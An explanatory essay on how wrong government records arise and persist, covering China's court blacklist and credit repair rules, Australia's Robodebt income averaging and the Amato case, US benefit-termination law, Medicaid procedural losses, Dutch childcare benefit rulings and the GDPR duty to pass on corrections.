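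The social credit system, as outsiders call it, is a collection of records that different bodies keep for different purposes. Yinchuan Municipal Government's *严重失信主体名单汇总* is a table of the national blacklists and the authority behind each one. Courts list people who defy judgments, finance departments list suppliers barred from government contracts, conscription offices list people who refuse military service, and labour departments list employers who owe migrant workers wages. Cities also run pilot schemes and pass their own rules, such as Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026), which covers residents and companies in one north-eastern city.

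A national platform passes records between agencies and has a public website, Credit China. Both belong to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. Bank credit reports are a separate system overseen by the central bank, as the lawyers Quan, Xia and Zheng explain in *无涉人行征信！简评《失信行为纠正后的信用信息修复管理办法（试行）》* (2023). The unified credit evaluation that the government plans is for companies, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported. In January 2026, NPC Observer's tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed the proposed national law as not enacted.

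### From an unpaid judgment to a refused ticket

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, opened its online list of dishonest judgment debtors in 2013. The list held more than 8.63 million entries by 27 June 2026, according to a news report on debt evasion, *老赖有钱不还 欠20家银行20亿 恶意逃废债手段频出* (2026). China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) gives six grounds for listing. The first is that a debtor can comply with a judgment but refuses. The others are mostly forms of obstruction, such as hiding property or breaking a spending ban.

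Debtors who cannot pay do not belong on this list. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes a separate restricted-consumption list for people without enough assets, which bars them from first-class travel, expensive hotels and buying property. A court that misjudges a debtor's finances can therefore put them on the harsher list. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court published model cases on telling the two groups apart, as Huanqiu's *严格区分失信、失能被执行人 最高法发布典型案例* (2025) reported.

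Other bodies then act on the listing, an arrangement known as joint punishment. In 2016 the Supreme People's Court and 43 other central institutions agreed to take part (Supreme People's Court Monitor, *Supreme People’s Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors*, 2016). The participants include the central bank, the ministries of education and public security, and the Communist Party's Central Organization Department, which manages appointments. A 2018 NDRC notice to provincial governments, *关于对失信主体加强信用监管的通知*, repeats the policy's slogan, "untrustworthy in one place, restricted everywhere".

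The best-known restrictions are on travel. Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, reports that the top court works with transport and financial bodies to stop listed people from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. According to Chambers, they also cannot borrow from regulated lenders, get a credit card, travel abroad, send their children to private schools or drive their own cars on expressways. Companies lose access to government contracts, licences and subsidies. The NDRC's explanatory note to the national penalty catalogue, *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明* (2025), also includes restrictions on holding posts among the permitted penalties.

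A debtor who can pay but refuses stays on the list until they pay or settle, the creditor asks the court to remove them, or a court reopens the judgment. Listings on the other grounds last two years, or up to five in serious cases. Huanqiu's *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* (2026) reported 2.34 million new listings in 2025 and 2.67 million removals through credit repair, the official term for earning removal from a list.

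### The right number for the wrong person

Chinese citizens have national identity numbers, so a ticket system can check a buyer against the court list without comparing names. The number doesn't help if the court has the wrong person. In the best-documented cases, somebody gave a court an innocent person's real details, and the later steps matched those details correctly.

Procuratorate Daily (2023), the prosecutors' newspaper, described the case of Jia, a 68-year-old waste collector in Shanxi province. In August 2022 his phone payments stopped working, and he learned that all his bank cards were frozen, including the one for his pension. The court told him he was on the blacklist over a 200,000 yuan credit card debt. In 2009 he had lent his identity card to a distant relative who was handling property papers for him. The relative kept a copy and used it in 2012 to get the credit card. Prosecutors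 found the relative through veterans' records, had experts examine the signature on the card application, and traced the phone number on it. They recommended a retrial in October, the court agreed in December, and by May 2023 it had ruled that Jia owed nothing.

A shared name can also put the wrong person in court. Procuratorate Daily (2025) reported that a woman named Xu had lent just over 20,000 yuan to a friend, Dai, and then lost touch with her. Xu knew only Dai's name, approximate age and home region, so she searched online, found several people with the same name and sued one of them at random. That was the wrong Dai, so Xu sued another, who was also the wrong person. Courts froze both women's accounts. The second woman agreed that the identity number and age in the court file were hers, but she had never met Xu.

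The same newspaper page describes a man named Lu, who was held jointly liable for more than 300,000 yuan after his brother used his name following a fatal road accident and again in court. Lu, Zhao and Wang (2023) reported on Yan, a 72-year-old dialysis patient who could not pay his medical bills because a court had frozen the account linked to his health insurance. A stranger had sued him over a loan of 257,000 yuan. Yan had received the court papers months earlier but ignored them because he knew he had borrowed nothing, and the court ruled against him in his absence.

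| Person | Where the error began | Learned of it | Cleared | On the blacklist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia | Relative used a copy of his identity card | August 2022 | By May 2023 | Yes |
| Second Dai | Creditor sued a namesake | September 2023 | By March 2025 | Not reported |
| Lu | Brother used his name in court | 2023 | May 2025 | Not reported |
| Yan | Creditor sued the wrong person | February 2023 | By August 2023 | Not reported |

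Only Jia's case is a confirmed wrong listing. The other three cases show how a false judgment arises, and a court that believed such a judgment could then list the person for refusing to obey it. Much of the harm came from account freezes, which the courts imposed directly. Lifting the travel ban and the other joint punishments would not have restored Jia's pension.

There is weaker evidence that people are blacklisted over debts they have already paid. In 2023, Procuratorate Daily reported that a man named Yuan in Suzhou had paid off his mortgage, then found that he and his company were on the blacklist. He suspected a fraudulent lawsuit. Prosecutors found that he had missed eight payments in 2016 and 2017, and that a court had then ordered him to pay the loan and the bank's legal costs. He had never paid the costs, about 7,800 yuan. The judgment was sound, but Yuan had not known about it,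 and he had taken the court's phone call for a scam.

Human Rights Watch describes the journalist Liu Hu, who lost a defamation case and wired the court the cost of a published apology. Months later he could not buy plane tickets, and an official told him for the first time that the money had not arrived. He paid at once but stayed on the blacklist, and the court demanded several times the usual price of an apology. In both accounts, people learned they had been listed only after the effects had begun, though neither account establishes that a court listed someone who had already met every obligation.

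There appears to be no published error rate for the court list or any of the others. The top court acknowledged in March 2026 that heavy caseloads had led to irregular enforcement, which was quite prominent in some regions, and it has begun a three-year campaign to tighten 27 steps in the process. It did not say how many listings were wrongful. The 2.67 million removals can't be used as an error count because they include people who paid debts they really owed. If one in 1,000 of the 2025 listings was wrong, that would be about 2,300 mistakes, and at one in 100 it would be about 23,000. The handful of reported cases is compatible with either figure. Most come from a newspaper run by prosecutors, which reports mistakes that prosecutors have corrected.

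### Where copies protect people, and where they trap them

How far a mistake spreads depends on which list it enters. The court list is connected to more bodies than most other lists, and a listing can also pass from a person to a business. In Beijing, companies may not issue prepaid cards if they are on the court list, or if their legal representative is on it because of an employer's violations, according to Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市失信惩戒措施补充清单（2025年版）* (2025). A wrong entry against a legal representative could therefore stop a company from issuing prepaid cards.

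Gaps between databases limit how far errors spread. Liu and Li Xiaolin, a lawyer whom a court had listed for an apology it thought insincere, could both still fly if they bought tickets in person with their passports, although the online system had refused Li's identity card. Such missed matches help people who are listed by mistake, but they also help debtors who are evading a judgment.

The same gaps can delay a correction. After three weeks of trying, Li reached an official, wrote a second apology and came off the travel blacklist. He then learned that he was still on another list that nobody had told him about, which barred him from applying for credit cards. The court asked for a further apology. Jia may have had a similar problem, because a false credit card debt would normally appear in his bank credit report as well as in the court's file. Quan and colleagues point out that the NDRC's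 repair rules do not cover those reports, and that fraudsters charge high fees for promising to clear them.

The same fine can also appear on both Credit China and the website of the market regulator, SAMR. SAMR's credit repair rules, *市场监督管理信用修复管理办法* (2025), have applied to its own website since 25 December 2025. To reduce duplication, a June 2025 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, makes Credit China the central place of publication and requires ministries, in principle, to stop publishing records from outside their own fields (reproduced in Wugang Social Credit Office, *关于转发《国务院办公厅印发<关于进一步完善信用修复制度的实施方案>的通知》的通知*, 2025).

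Fewer public copies would make a wrong record easier to trace, but how soon it is removed would still depend on the body that made the listing. According to the Yinchuan table, Credit China takes down a blacklist entry within three working days of receiving the removal from that body. If a court or ministry sends the removal a month late, the person stays on the site for an extra month even if Credit China meets its deadline.

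### Correcting a false record and repairing a true one

Two national catalogues limit what officials may record and how they may punish. NDRC's *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》的说明* (2025) explains that the first contains 13 categories of data, among them court judgments, administrative decisions, professional qualifications and the performance of contracts. The second contains 14 penalties. Some, such as bans on leaving the country, reduce people's rights, while others only withhold advantages, such as access to publicly funded projects. Agencies may go beyond either catalogue only if a law, regulation or central policy document allows it. GMT8 Press reported that new editions replaced the 2025 ones in April 2026, with the same numbers of categories and penalties.

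The catalogues apply to individuals and companies. They protect people against officials who invent new offences or punishments, but not against false records of a permitted type. Jia's debt came from a court judgment, a type of record the data catalogue permits.

The NDRC's credit repair measures of November 2025, in force since 1 April 2026, govern the removal of records. Wugang Social Credit Office's *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026) reproduces the full text. Repair is for accurate records, and applicants must have put the matter right, fulfilled every obligation, waited out a minimum period and publicly promised that their documents are genuine. According to *Corporate Reputation in China*, by the law firm CMS, companies' minor records, such as small fines, stay public for at most three months, if they appear at all. Larger fines stay public for three months to a year, and the most serious matters,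 including blacklist entries, for one to three years.

The measures give people a right to object, separate from repair, if the published information about them is wrong or has stayed up too long. Repair doesn't suit a person whose record is false, because they have no misconduct to put right.

| | Repairing a true record | Objecting to a false one |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant must show | Obligations met, plus a public promise | Evidence that the published record is wrong |
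| Minimum wait | None for minor records, 3 months for general ones, 1 year for serious ones | None |
| Time for a decision | Usually 10 working days, with up to 10 more for difficult cases | 1 working day to forward the objection and 7 to check it, or longer for difficult cases |
| Who decides | The body that made the record | The body that made the record |

The process in the last row is a problem for anyone with a false record, because the office that made the mistake also judges the objection. An objection is also unlikely to help if the office accurately copied a wrong judgment, which is why Jia needed a retrial.

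When a company challenges a fine before a court or review body, the record normally stays public until the case ends, unless the court or review body finds that enforcement should stop. If a regulator wrongly imposes a large fine, a company that pays it and applies for repair can be off Credit China in about three and a half months. If it instead refuses to pay and takes nine months to get the fine overturned, the record can stay up the whole time. Firms that depend on bids or loans therefore have a reason to pay first, even if they then sue to recover the money.

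If the fine is overturned, the authority that imposed it must promptly report this to the platforms, which must promptly delete or amend the record. The measures do not define "promptly" in days. Private credit services that take data from Credit China must keep their copies consistent with it, and the platform's operator can cut off those that do not. The measures do not require customers who have already bought a report from one of these services to correct their copies.

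In principle the measures cover individuals too, but Credit China does not normally publish individuals' records, so the publication periods matter mainly to companies. The court list does name individuals, and the courts have their own grounds for removing them. The central bank's *Q&As on the Notice of the People’s Bank of China on Arrangements* describes a one-off repair of individuals' bank credit reports. The repair hid overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan each, dating from 2020 to 2025, if the borrower had repaid them by 31 March 2026. Like the NDRC's repair procedure, it forgives real defaults. It would not have helped Jia, whose false debt was twenty times the limit.

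### Surveillance, debt collection or an unfinished project

Observers disagree about this system's purpose, and their views imply different things about its errors. Human Rights Watch thought China was building a surveillance system in which petty officials could limit anyone's rights. Its forecast of a national score has not come true, but its two cases remain relevant because Li and Liu were both restricted after defamation judgments over published words. A court that enforces such judgments can punish speech without scoring anyone, and a wrong or spiteful judgment brings the same travel ban as an unpaid loan.

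The courts present the list as a way to make debtors pay, and report that 18.85 million have met their obligations under its pressure. That figure does not show how many would have paid anyway. Creditors do have trouble collecting from some debtors. The June 2026 news report describes a businessman, Chen Jindi, who had been on the list for five years and by creditors' estimates still owed about 2 billion yuan to some 20 banks. Cao reports on a debtor named Gu who took 25 trips abroad despite the restrictions. People who try to evade the list can evidently do so for years, but someone like Jia, who did not know he was on it, had no chance to plan around it.

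A third group of scholars sees the system as an unfinished administrative project. The legal scholar Backer (2025) wrote on his blog that the experiment "has fractured", as officials in separate silos competed to control the data, the coding and the punishments. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, also finds that rival bureaucracies and local differences shaped a system that outsiders often think is unified. This reading best explains how Li could leave one list and remain on another. It fits both the courts' account, since a debt-collection tool can be badly connected, and some of Human Rights Watch's fears, since a fragmented system can still treat people arbitrarily.

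The government is trying to make the system less fragmented. *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* (Interesse, 2025) describes guidelines from March 2025 that call for common rules, more data sharing, and new blacklists for property, internet services, recruitment and energy contracts. More data sharing would spread wrong listings to more places, but it could also spread corrections if agencies send them as reliably as they send listings. The guidelines also require a legal basis for every penalty, a right of appeal and clear notice, which neither Li nor Liu received before a ticket system rejected them.

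## Who has to prove that the record is wrong?

In China, people who object to a false entry on Credit China must bring evidence against it. Courts in the United States and Australia start from nearly the opposite rule, that an agency needs evidence before it ends a benefit or claims a debt. The burden of proof matters most when neither side produces evidence. Data matching creates many such cases, when an agency writes to a claimant about a discrepancy and gets no answer.

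### Evidence before the money stops

In the late 1960s, New York City could end a family's welfare payments without notice. After recipients sued, the city introduced a procedure in which a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor sent a letter with the reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. If that official agreed that payments should end, they stopped at once, and the recipient could have a hearing in person only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first. Recipients were entitled to detailed reasons, to speak to the person deciding and to question witnesses against them. The decision-maker had to be impartial and must not have taken part in the decision under review, though earlier involvement in the case did not always disqualify them. They also had to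 give reasons for their decision and name the evidence behind it. The Court's main ground was that a mistaken termination can take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that someone who has to find food and rent money is badly placed to fight an agency.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court declined to extend this to disability benefits. George Eldridge had filled in a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency had obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency wrote to him that it thought his disability had ended, explained why and gave him time to add information. He replied that it already had enough evidence, and his benefits stopped. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, treats these steps as sufficient, partly because medical evidence can be judged well from written reports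 and partly because eligibility for disability benefits does not depend on poverty.

*Mathews* shows that an agency ending a benefit does not always have to prove that the person is ineligible, because under American law disabled workers have a continuing burden of showing that they cannot work. But the agency in that case still had to collect evidence, summarise it for Eldridge and consider his reply before it stopped paying him.

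Under the ruling, courts weigh three factors: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision together with the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. The second factor is closely related to precision. In the earlier example, an independent check cut the share of wrong flags from 52% to 19%. A court would need figures like these to apply the test to a data match, and agencies have often not kept them.

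### What the Amato orders held about averaged income

Australian law is stricter with the agency over past overpayments. Under the Social Security Act, a payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" the legislation makes it one, usually because the person was not entitled to the money. In *The New Digital Future for Welfare*, Carney (2018) argued that Centrelink had always been legally responsible for the evidence when people could not easily provide records.

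Deanna Amato's case tested this. She received A$2,882.20 in Austudy, a student payment, between April and June 2012, and reported her wages each fortnight. In March 2018 the department demanded A$3,215.38, a debt of A$2,924.28 plus a penalty. As Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) set out, the department had averaged a café's annual wage figure and used the result instead of the amounts she had reported. It had also charged her for a fortnight in which it had paid her nothing, so the debt exceeded the benefit.

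The department sent eight letters to an address she had left. She had no duty to report the move because she no longer received a payment. In September 2018 the department took her whole tax refund, A$1,709.87, and she found out the following January. When she complained, staff removed the extra fortnight and left the rest of the debt in place. The department used its powers to get records from her employer and her bank only after she sued, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). Those records showed that she had been overpaid A$1.48.

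The government conceded the case in November 2019. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the court's orders, which found "no probative material" for the assumption that Amato had earned her income equally across the fortnights. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019). This means that the annual total by itself was no evidence of what she had earned in any particular fortnight, which is a stronger finding than that the average was inaccurate.

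Both sides agreed to these orders, so no judge decided the points after a contested hearing. Amato's lawyers had also argued that the scheme reversed the burden of proof without any authority in the Act. The government conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful, so the court did not rule on that argument separately. The concessions nearly settle it, though, because if an average proves nothing, a person's failure to reply to it cannot make it proof.

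In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement of a class action and extended the result to about 433,000 people. The judge called it fundamental that the state have a proper legal basis for a debt before asserting it, and pointed to the "profound asymmetry" in resources and information between the government and the people it pursued. The court declared debts based solely on averaging invalid unless the department had other evidence that the person probably earned a constant wage. An average can still count, then, when a contract or a run of payslips shows steady pay.

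About 202,000 members of the class got no money from the settlement. The department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied, in many cases after receiving a Robodebt notice. The judge thought their claims were weak. The law that defeated Robodebt protects people from debts that have no evidence to support them, but protects them much less from pressure to produce that evidence themselves.

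### How the burden moves without a change in the law

Parliament never shifted the burden of proof to benefit recipients, and the department denied that the burden had moved. A senior official told a Senate committee in 2017 that staff had always asked people to find evidence of their own income, and Glenn confirmed that they had. But if people found none, Robodebt averaged their income, whereas an officer would previously have asked the employer.

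The letters helped to shift the burden of proof because they assumed that the discrepancy was real. *Challenging debts*, the Australian parliamentary committee's chapter on disputes, records the complaint of an advocate, Tom, who had asked the minister's office how a client could "update" income that was already correct. Some debt notices contained no calculation. One lawyer used freedom of information law to get the figures behind a client's debt and received a printout full of acronyms, which a team at a leading law firm could not interpret. Michigan's questionnaire also left out the facts behind the accusation. Eldridge, by contrast, had the agency's reasons when he replied.

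Recipients at first had 21 days to respond. Glenn concluded that this was not reasonable or fair in all circumstances, given how hard it was to reconstruct old income and how many people might not have received the letter. People could ask for more time, but it was unclear how. The department later allowed 28 days from when the letter arrived. One complainant, Ms G, learned of her debt a few days before she gave birth. Her baby was ill in hospital, and by the time she could deal with the debt, five weeks later, it was with a collection agency. About 6,600 people first heard of a possible debt from a debt collector.

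The evidence was also old and held by other people. The tax office requires people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, but the reviews went back six or seven. Some employers had closed, changed their payroll systems or paid in cash, and a few were former partners from violent relationships. Unlike recipients, the department could legally compel employers and banks to hand over records, but part of the planned saving came from no longer using that power.

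Sometimes the agency already held the evidence. The tax data listed Ms H as working for one business throughout 2010-11, and the software averaged her wages over the year, which produced most or all of a debt of A$5,874.53. She told Centrelink that she had left in November 2010. Centrelink asked for payslips or a separation certificate, but the business had changed hands several times. When she asked whether staff could contact the employer, they told her that was her responsibility. Centrelink had in fact contacted the employer in December 2010 and confirmed the date she left, and a note of this was still on her file. Her debt was reduced to zero in January 2017.

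People who did not respond were charged the 10% penalty as well as the averaged debt. The law reserves that penalty for people who refuse or fail to provide information without a reasonable excuse, but the first letters warned of the penalty without mentioning this exception. Someone whose letter went to an old address had little chance to offer an excuse for not answering it.

### The case for asking claimants

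Agencies have good reasons to ask the claimant first. People know when they worked, who lives with them and whether they went abroad, and a short answer from them may settle what an investigator would need weeks to establish. Most benefits also require people to report changes, so an agency that asks about an unreported change is mostly requesting information the person already had to provide. Even the Senate committee that criticised the scheme accepted that people may know more about their affairs than the department does.

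Agencies also ask claimants to prove the record wrong because of the cost of checking it themselves. The department expected about 783,000 reviews in 2016-17, far more than its officers could investigate by hand before writing to claimants. An agency can't always drop a case when the claimant doesn't reply, because people who had concealed income could then escape review by ignoring the letter.

These reasons justify asking the person for information, but not deciding the case because a letter went unanswered. The burden of proof is reversed when the agency turns a flag into an adverse decision solely because it got no reply. The agency can set a deadline, send reminders and insist on an answer, but if none comes, it has to look for evidence elsewhere. It can do this for wages, because employers and banks have records. Once there was a court case, the department put together Amato's file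 without great effort. Glenn similarly suggested that where someone had genuinely tried and failed to find records, the department should use its own powers to get them and reconsider who should bear the risk of incomplete information.

The Senate committee wanted the department to start by checking its own files. The Australian Council of Social Service told the committee that officers used to compare the tax data with the income people had reported before contacting anyone. Under Robodebt, they did this only if someone asked for a reassessment. A welfare rights group in South Australia saw several cases in which an officer examined the records in detail only after a client asked for information, then found that the debt was wrong or did not exist. The committee's *Conclusions and recommendations*, published by the Parliament of Australia, called for a halt to Robodebt until the department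 had fixed the procedural flaws. The government refused, as Computerworld reported in *Government rejects call to suspend Centrelink 'robo-debt' system*.

Harder cases involve facts that no third party records, such as whether a couple has separated. An agency may reasonably stop a current benefit if the claimant has seen its evidence and had time to answer but doesn't reply, since the claimant has to remain eligible. HMRC suspended Child Benefit before families had any chance to answer. The argument for acting on a claimant's silence is weaker for an old debt. A former recipient like Amato has no continuing duty to the agency, may not know that it is looking for her, and is being asked to return money rather than to justify the next payment.

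### What silence costs

In the earlier example, the match flagged 18,000 ineligible people and 19,600 eligible ones. Suppose the agency writes to all of them and treats silence as an admission. Suppose also that all the ineligible people lose their payments and every eligible person who replies clears the flag. If 15% of the eligible people do not reply, 2,940 people lose money they are owed.

| Share of eligible people who do not answer | Eligible people who lose payments | Wrong decisions as a share of all stopped payments |
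|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,940 | 14% |
| 30% | 5,880 | 25% |
| 60% | 11,760 | 40% |

Asking people by letter helps a great deal, because without the letters the agency would have stopped payments to all 19,600. But the result depends heavily on how many people answer, and the accuracy of the match does not determine that. The last row uses the share of people who made no contact in the department's 2015 pilot. An independent check before the letters go out would leave 3,920 wrong flags, and if 15% of those people did not answer, only 588 eligible people would lose their payments.

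Not replying is some evidence of ineligibility if ineligible people are less likely to reply. Suppose 60% of them don't reply, against 15% of eligible people. Then 13,740 people don't reply, and about one in five of them is eligible. If both groups failed to reply at the same rate, 52% of those who didn't reply would be eligible, the same share as among everyone who was sent the letter. An agency can't tell which is the case unless it investigates a sample of the people who didn't reply. Glenn recommended that the department include such people when it tests its debts.

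The largest body of evidence on people who do not respond comes from Medicaid. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept everyone enrolled. When that condition ended in spring 2023, states had to recheck more than 90 million people. By September 2024, KFF, an American health research organisation, had counted more than 25 million who had lost coverage. In 69% of cases the reason was procedural, meaning that the state ended coverage because the renewal was incomplete, not because it had found the person ineligible. For instance, a form might have gone to an old address or not come back.

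Some procedural losses were not mistakes, because the person had found a job with health insurance and saw no reason to return the form. But in 2022 the US health department forecast that about 15 million people would leave Medicaid and that 6.8 million of them would still be eligible. When KFF surveyed people who had lost coverage, nearly half had Medicaid again, and almost a quarter had no insurance. Some of those who returned may have become eligible only later, when their income fell, so the survey can't show exactly what share were eligible when they lost coverage. Even if only one in four of the roughly 17 million procedural losses involved an eligible person, more than 4 million people lost coverage they qualified for.

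In some of these cases the state already had proof that the person qualified. States were supposed to check wage records and other data first, and to send a form only if the data did not show whether the person was eligible. In 2023 federal officials found that systems in about 30 states were making this check for a whole household instead of for each person. A child could lose coverage because a parent had not returned a form, even if the data showed that the child was eligible. Nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back.

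### Who is least able to answer

Some claimants are more likely than others to fail to respond. The Federation of Ethnic Communities' Councils told the Senate committee that many migrants faced several barriers at once, such as a lack of English, digital skills and familiarity with government offices, and could deal with officials only face to face. But Centrelink staff had instructions to send people back to the website. One person made three bus trips of an hour and a quarter to a Centrelink office before staff resolved the case. Legal advisers in Tasmania described clients who spent a large part of their benefit on internet access and phone credit to deal with the department. People who had a disability, or cared for someone with one, were short of time as well as money.

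Legal help was scarce, and many recipients never sought it because they did not think of the debt as a legal problem. WEstjustice, a community legal centre, estimated that fewer than ten lawyers in the state of Victoria knew Centrelink law well. Some people who did reply gave up partway. Advisers got one woman's debt reduced from about A$14,000 to A$7,000, but the process had exhausted her, so she paid the remainder even though she did not believe she owed it. Students told their union they had paid because they feared a dispute would affect future payments.

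The same people may also be more likely to be wrongly flagged, since migrants' names and addresses are harder to link. The two disadvantages multiply. Suppose a match wrongly flags 2% of eligible claimants in general, and 15% of those flagged do not answer. Then 0.3% of eligible claimants lose their payments. In a group whose records are harder to link, suppose the match wrongly flags 6%, and 40% of those do not answer, perhaps because they read the language of the letter poorly. Then 2.4% lose their payments, eight times the general rate, although the same match and deadline apply to everyone.

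## Why do corrections fail to catch up with the error?

Corrections lag because most are made one case at a time, while errors can affect many people at once. A claimant who proves a record wrong usually gets only one decision changed. The rule that produced the decision stays in use, other agencies keep their copies of the record, and compensation can take a decade.

### Appeals that fixed one debt at a time

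People with a Robodebt debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed each case afresh and could replace the department's decision with its own. The first hearing was private, with the claimant the only party present, and the tribunal did not publish the result. Either side could challenge that result at a second hearing, which both had to attend and which usually ended in a published decision.

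In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Federal Court judge Kyrou (2024) reports that 431 first-hearing decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the legal basis for averaging, while about 114 accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. The department therefore lost the argument about four times in five. But the 431 decisions amount to only about one for every 1,000 of the 433,000 people with Robodebt debts.

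None of these losses became a public ruling, because claimants who won the first hearing had no reason to ask for a second. The department did have a reason, but it never asked for one. In March 2017 the legal scholar Terry Carney, who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. Before the hearing he had sent the department questions of law and invited it to attend. It did not attend, and its written reply skipped two questions and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. The department then decided that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling. Kyrou says it should have told the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it did not.

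In May 2018 a recommendation within the department advised against challenging another loss because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reported the Royal Commission's finding that the silence had shielded the Department of Social Services from bad publicity.

The department argued that because tribunal members disagreed, it could reject the reasoning of those who ruled against it. The 114 contrary decisions give this some support, and a tribunal decision settles only the case in front of it. But an agency that thinks a tribunal has misread the law can appeal and get a ruling that applies to everyone. The judge who approved the 2021 class action settlement, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), thought the Commonwealth could have spared people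 the hardship by either heeding the decisions or appealing against them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made four recommendations to address this gap. Services Australia should identify first-hearing cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials (20.1). It should train its lawyers in the rules on appeals and in their duty to give due regard to tribunal decisions (20.2). The Department of Social Services should tell its secretary, who had not known about the rulings against averaging, about significant decisions (20.3). The new tribunal should publish first-hearing decisions that involve significant legal conclusions or have policy implications (20.4).

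The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle, and a new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. Its president must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and report systemic problems to ministers. The president can also refer a case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must consider, and the tribunal can compel an agency to attend. Kyrou thinks that with these powers the tribunal would have tackled Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could still have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle the case.

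Publishing a tribunal's decisions does not oblige an agency to follow them. In August 2024, shortly before it closed, the old tribunal published a decision that cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment. Two months later the department announced that it would keep using its own interpretation of the law. A year after the Royal Commission, the Ombudsman examined how four agencies learn from appeals. Services Australia was one of two that could not identify an agency-wide approach, and none of the four had published one.

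### When the highest court agreed with the agency

Dutch parents could get a public ruling from a high court, but from 2011 until October 2019 the court accepted full recovery of benefits by the tax authority. This court, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, hears final appeals over benefits. Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the court's review of its own conduct, counts 1,591 rulings on childcare benefit between 2008 and 2020. About 1,000 of them concerned benefits that the authority had set to zero.

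The review traces the strict approach to the first cases. The law did not specify what should happen when parents could not account for all the money. In 2011 and 2012 the court mostly saw parents who could show few or no payments. One family could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 it had received, and the court thought it reasonable to reclaim everything. From late 2012 it also heard cases from parents who had paid some of the costs, or had missed only part of their own contribution. It applied the same rule to them, so parents with smaller faults also had to repay the whole benefit.

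The tax authority argued that if it reclaimed only the missing contribution, parents would have no financial reason to pay it, because it could check so few of them. That is a fair argument for a penalty on top of the missing amount, but not for taking the same €12,000 from a parent who was €500 short as from one who had paid nothing. The judges also gave weight to parliament's deliberate choice to leave out a hardship clause, and they ruled at a time of constant news about benefit fraud.

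The district court in Rotterdam read the law differently and was already reducing benefits in proportion to the fault. It wrote to the Council of State about the problem, and judges from both levels discussed the letter in February 2014, but the Council kept its interpretation for more than five years. Bouwmeester found that the Council consistently overruled milder decisions by lower courts. The tax authority then treated the Council's rulings as proof that the law required full recovery, so parents' appeals strengthened the practice they were challenging.

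The court changed course in two rulings on 23 October 2019. Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), in a commentary on one of them, note that the authority now had to weigh the parent's interests. In the other, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the court found that the existing law left room to calculate the benefit differently when a parent had paid part of the costs. The law had therefore not forced the court into its earlier reading. After a review, the court concluded that it could and should have changed its position sooner, and it apologised to the parents.

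One family's win in court did not resolve the other families' cases. The authority had stopped the benefits of the CAF 11 families over suspicions about their childcare provider. One of these families went to court after the authority reclaimed its benefit for 2014 because it had not paid all its childcare costs. The Council of State found that the family could not pay for September to December because the authority had suddenly stopped its benefit, as Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported. The National Ombudsman then had to ask the government again, as he had in 2017, to offer a solution to all the families, 235 by a later count. The authority kept litigating, and in April 2019 it lost another of these cases, in which it had relied on a €115 gap in one year's payments, Nextens reported.

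### Copies that nobody recalls

When an agency corrects a record, the bodies that received earlier copies still hold the wrong version. Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is meant to deal with this. An organisation that corrects or erases someone's personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also tell them who the recipients are. Guides for organisations often mention only erasure, as Secure Privacy's *GDPR Article 17 Right to Erasure* does, but the duty covers corrections too.

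The duty to pass on corrections works only if the organisation knows who received the data. The Dutch benefits department did not know this, and it rarely had a correction to pass on because it deleted hardly any entries from its fraud list.

A suspicion is also harder to correct than a wrong address. An entry saying that staff suspected a parent in 2015 is still accurate after the suspicion proves groundless, because staff did suspect the parent. To protect the parent, the agency would have to erase the entry or add the outcome, then notify everyone who had received the suspicion. Article 19 does not require recipients to reopen past decisions. A creditor that turned down a debt settlement because of the suspicion could correct its file and leave the refusal in place.

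Even when each recipient of a correction is likely to apply it, a wrong record can survive somewhere. Suppose an agency notifies ten organizations, and each independently has a 90% chance of correcting its copy. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, at least one wrong copy remains, which is enough to produce a new flag the next time an agency uses it in a match.

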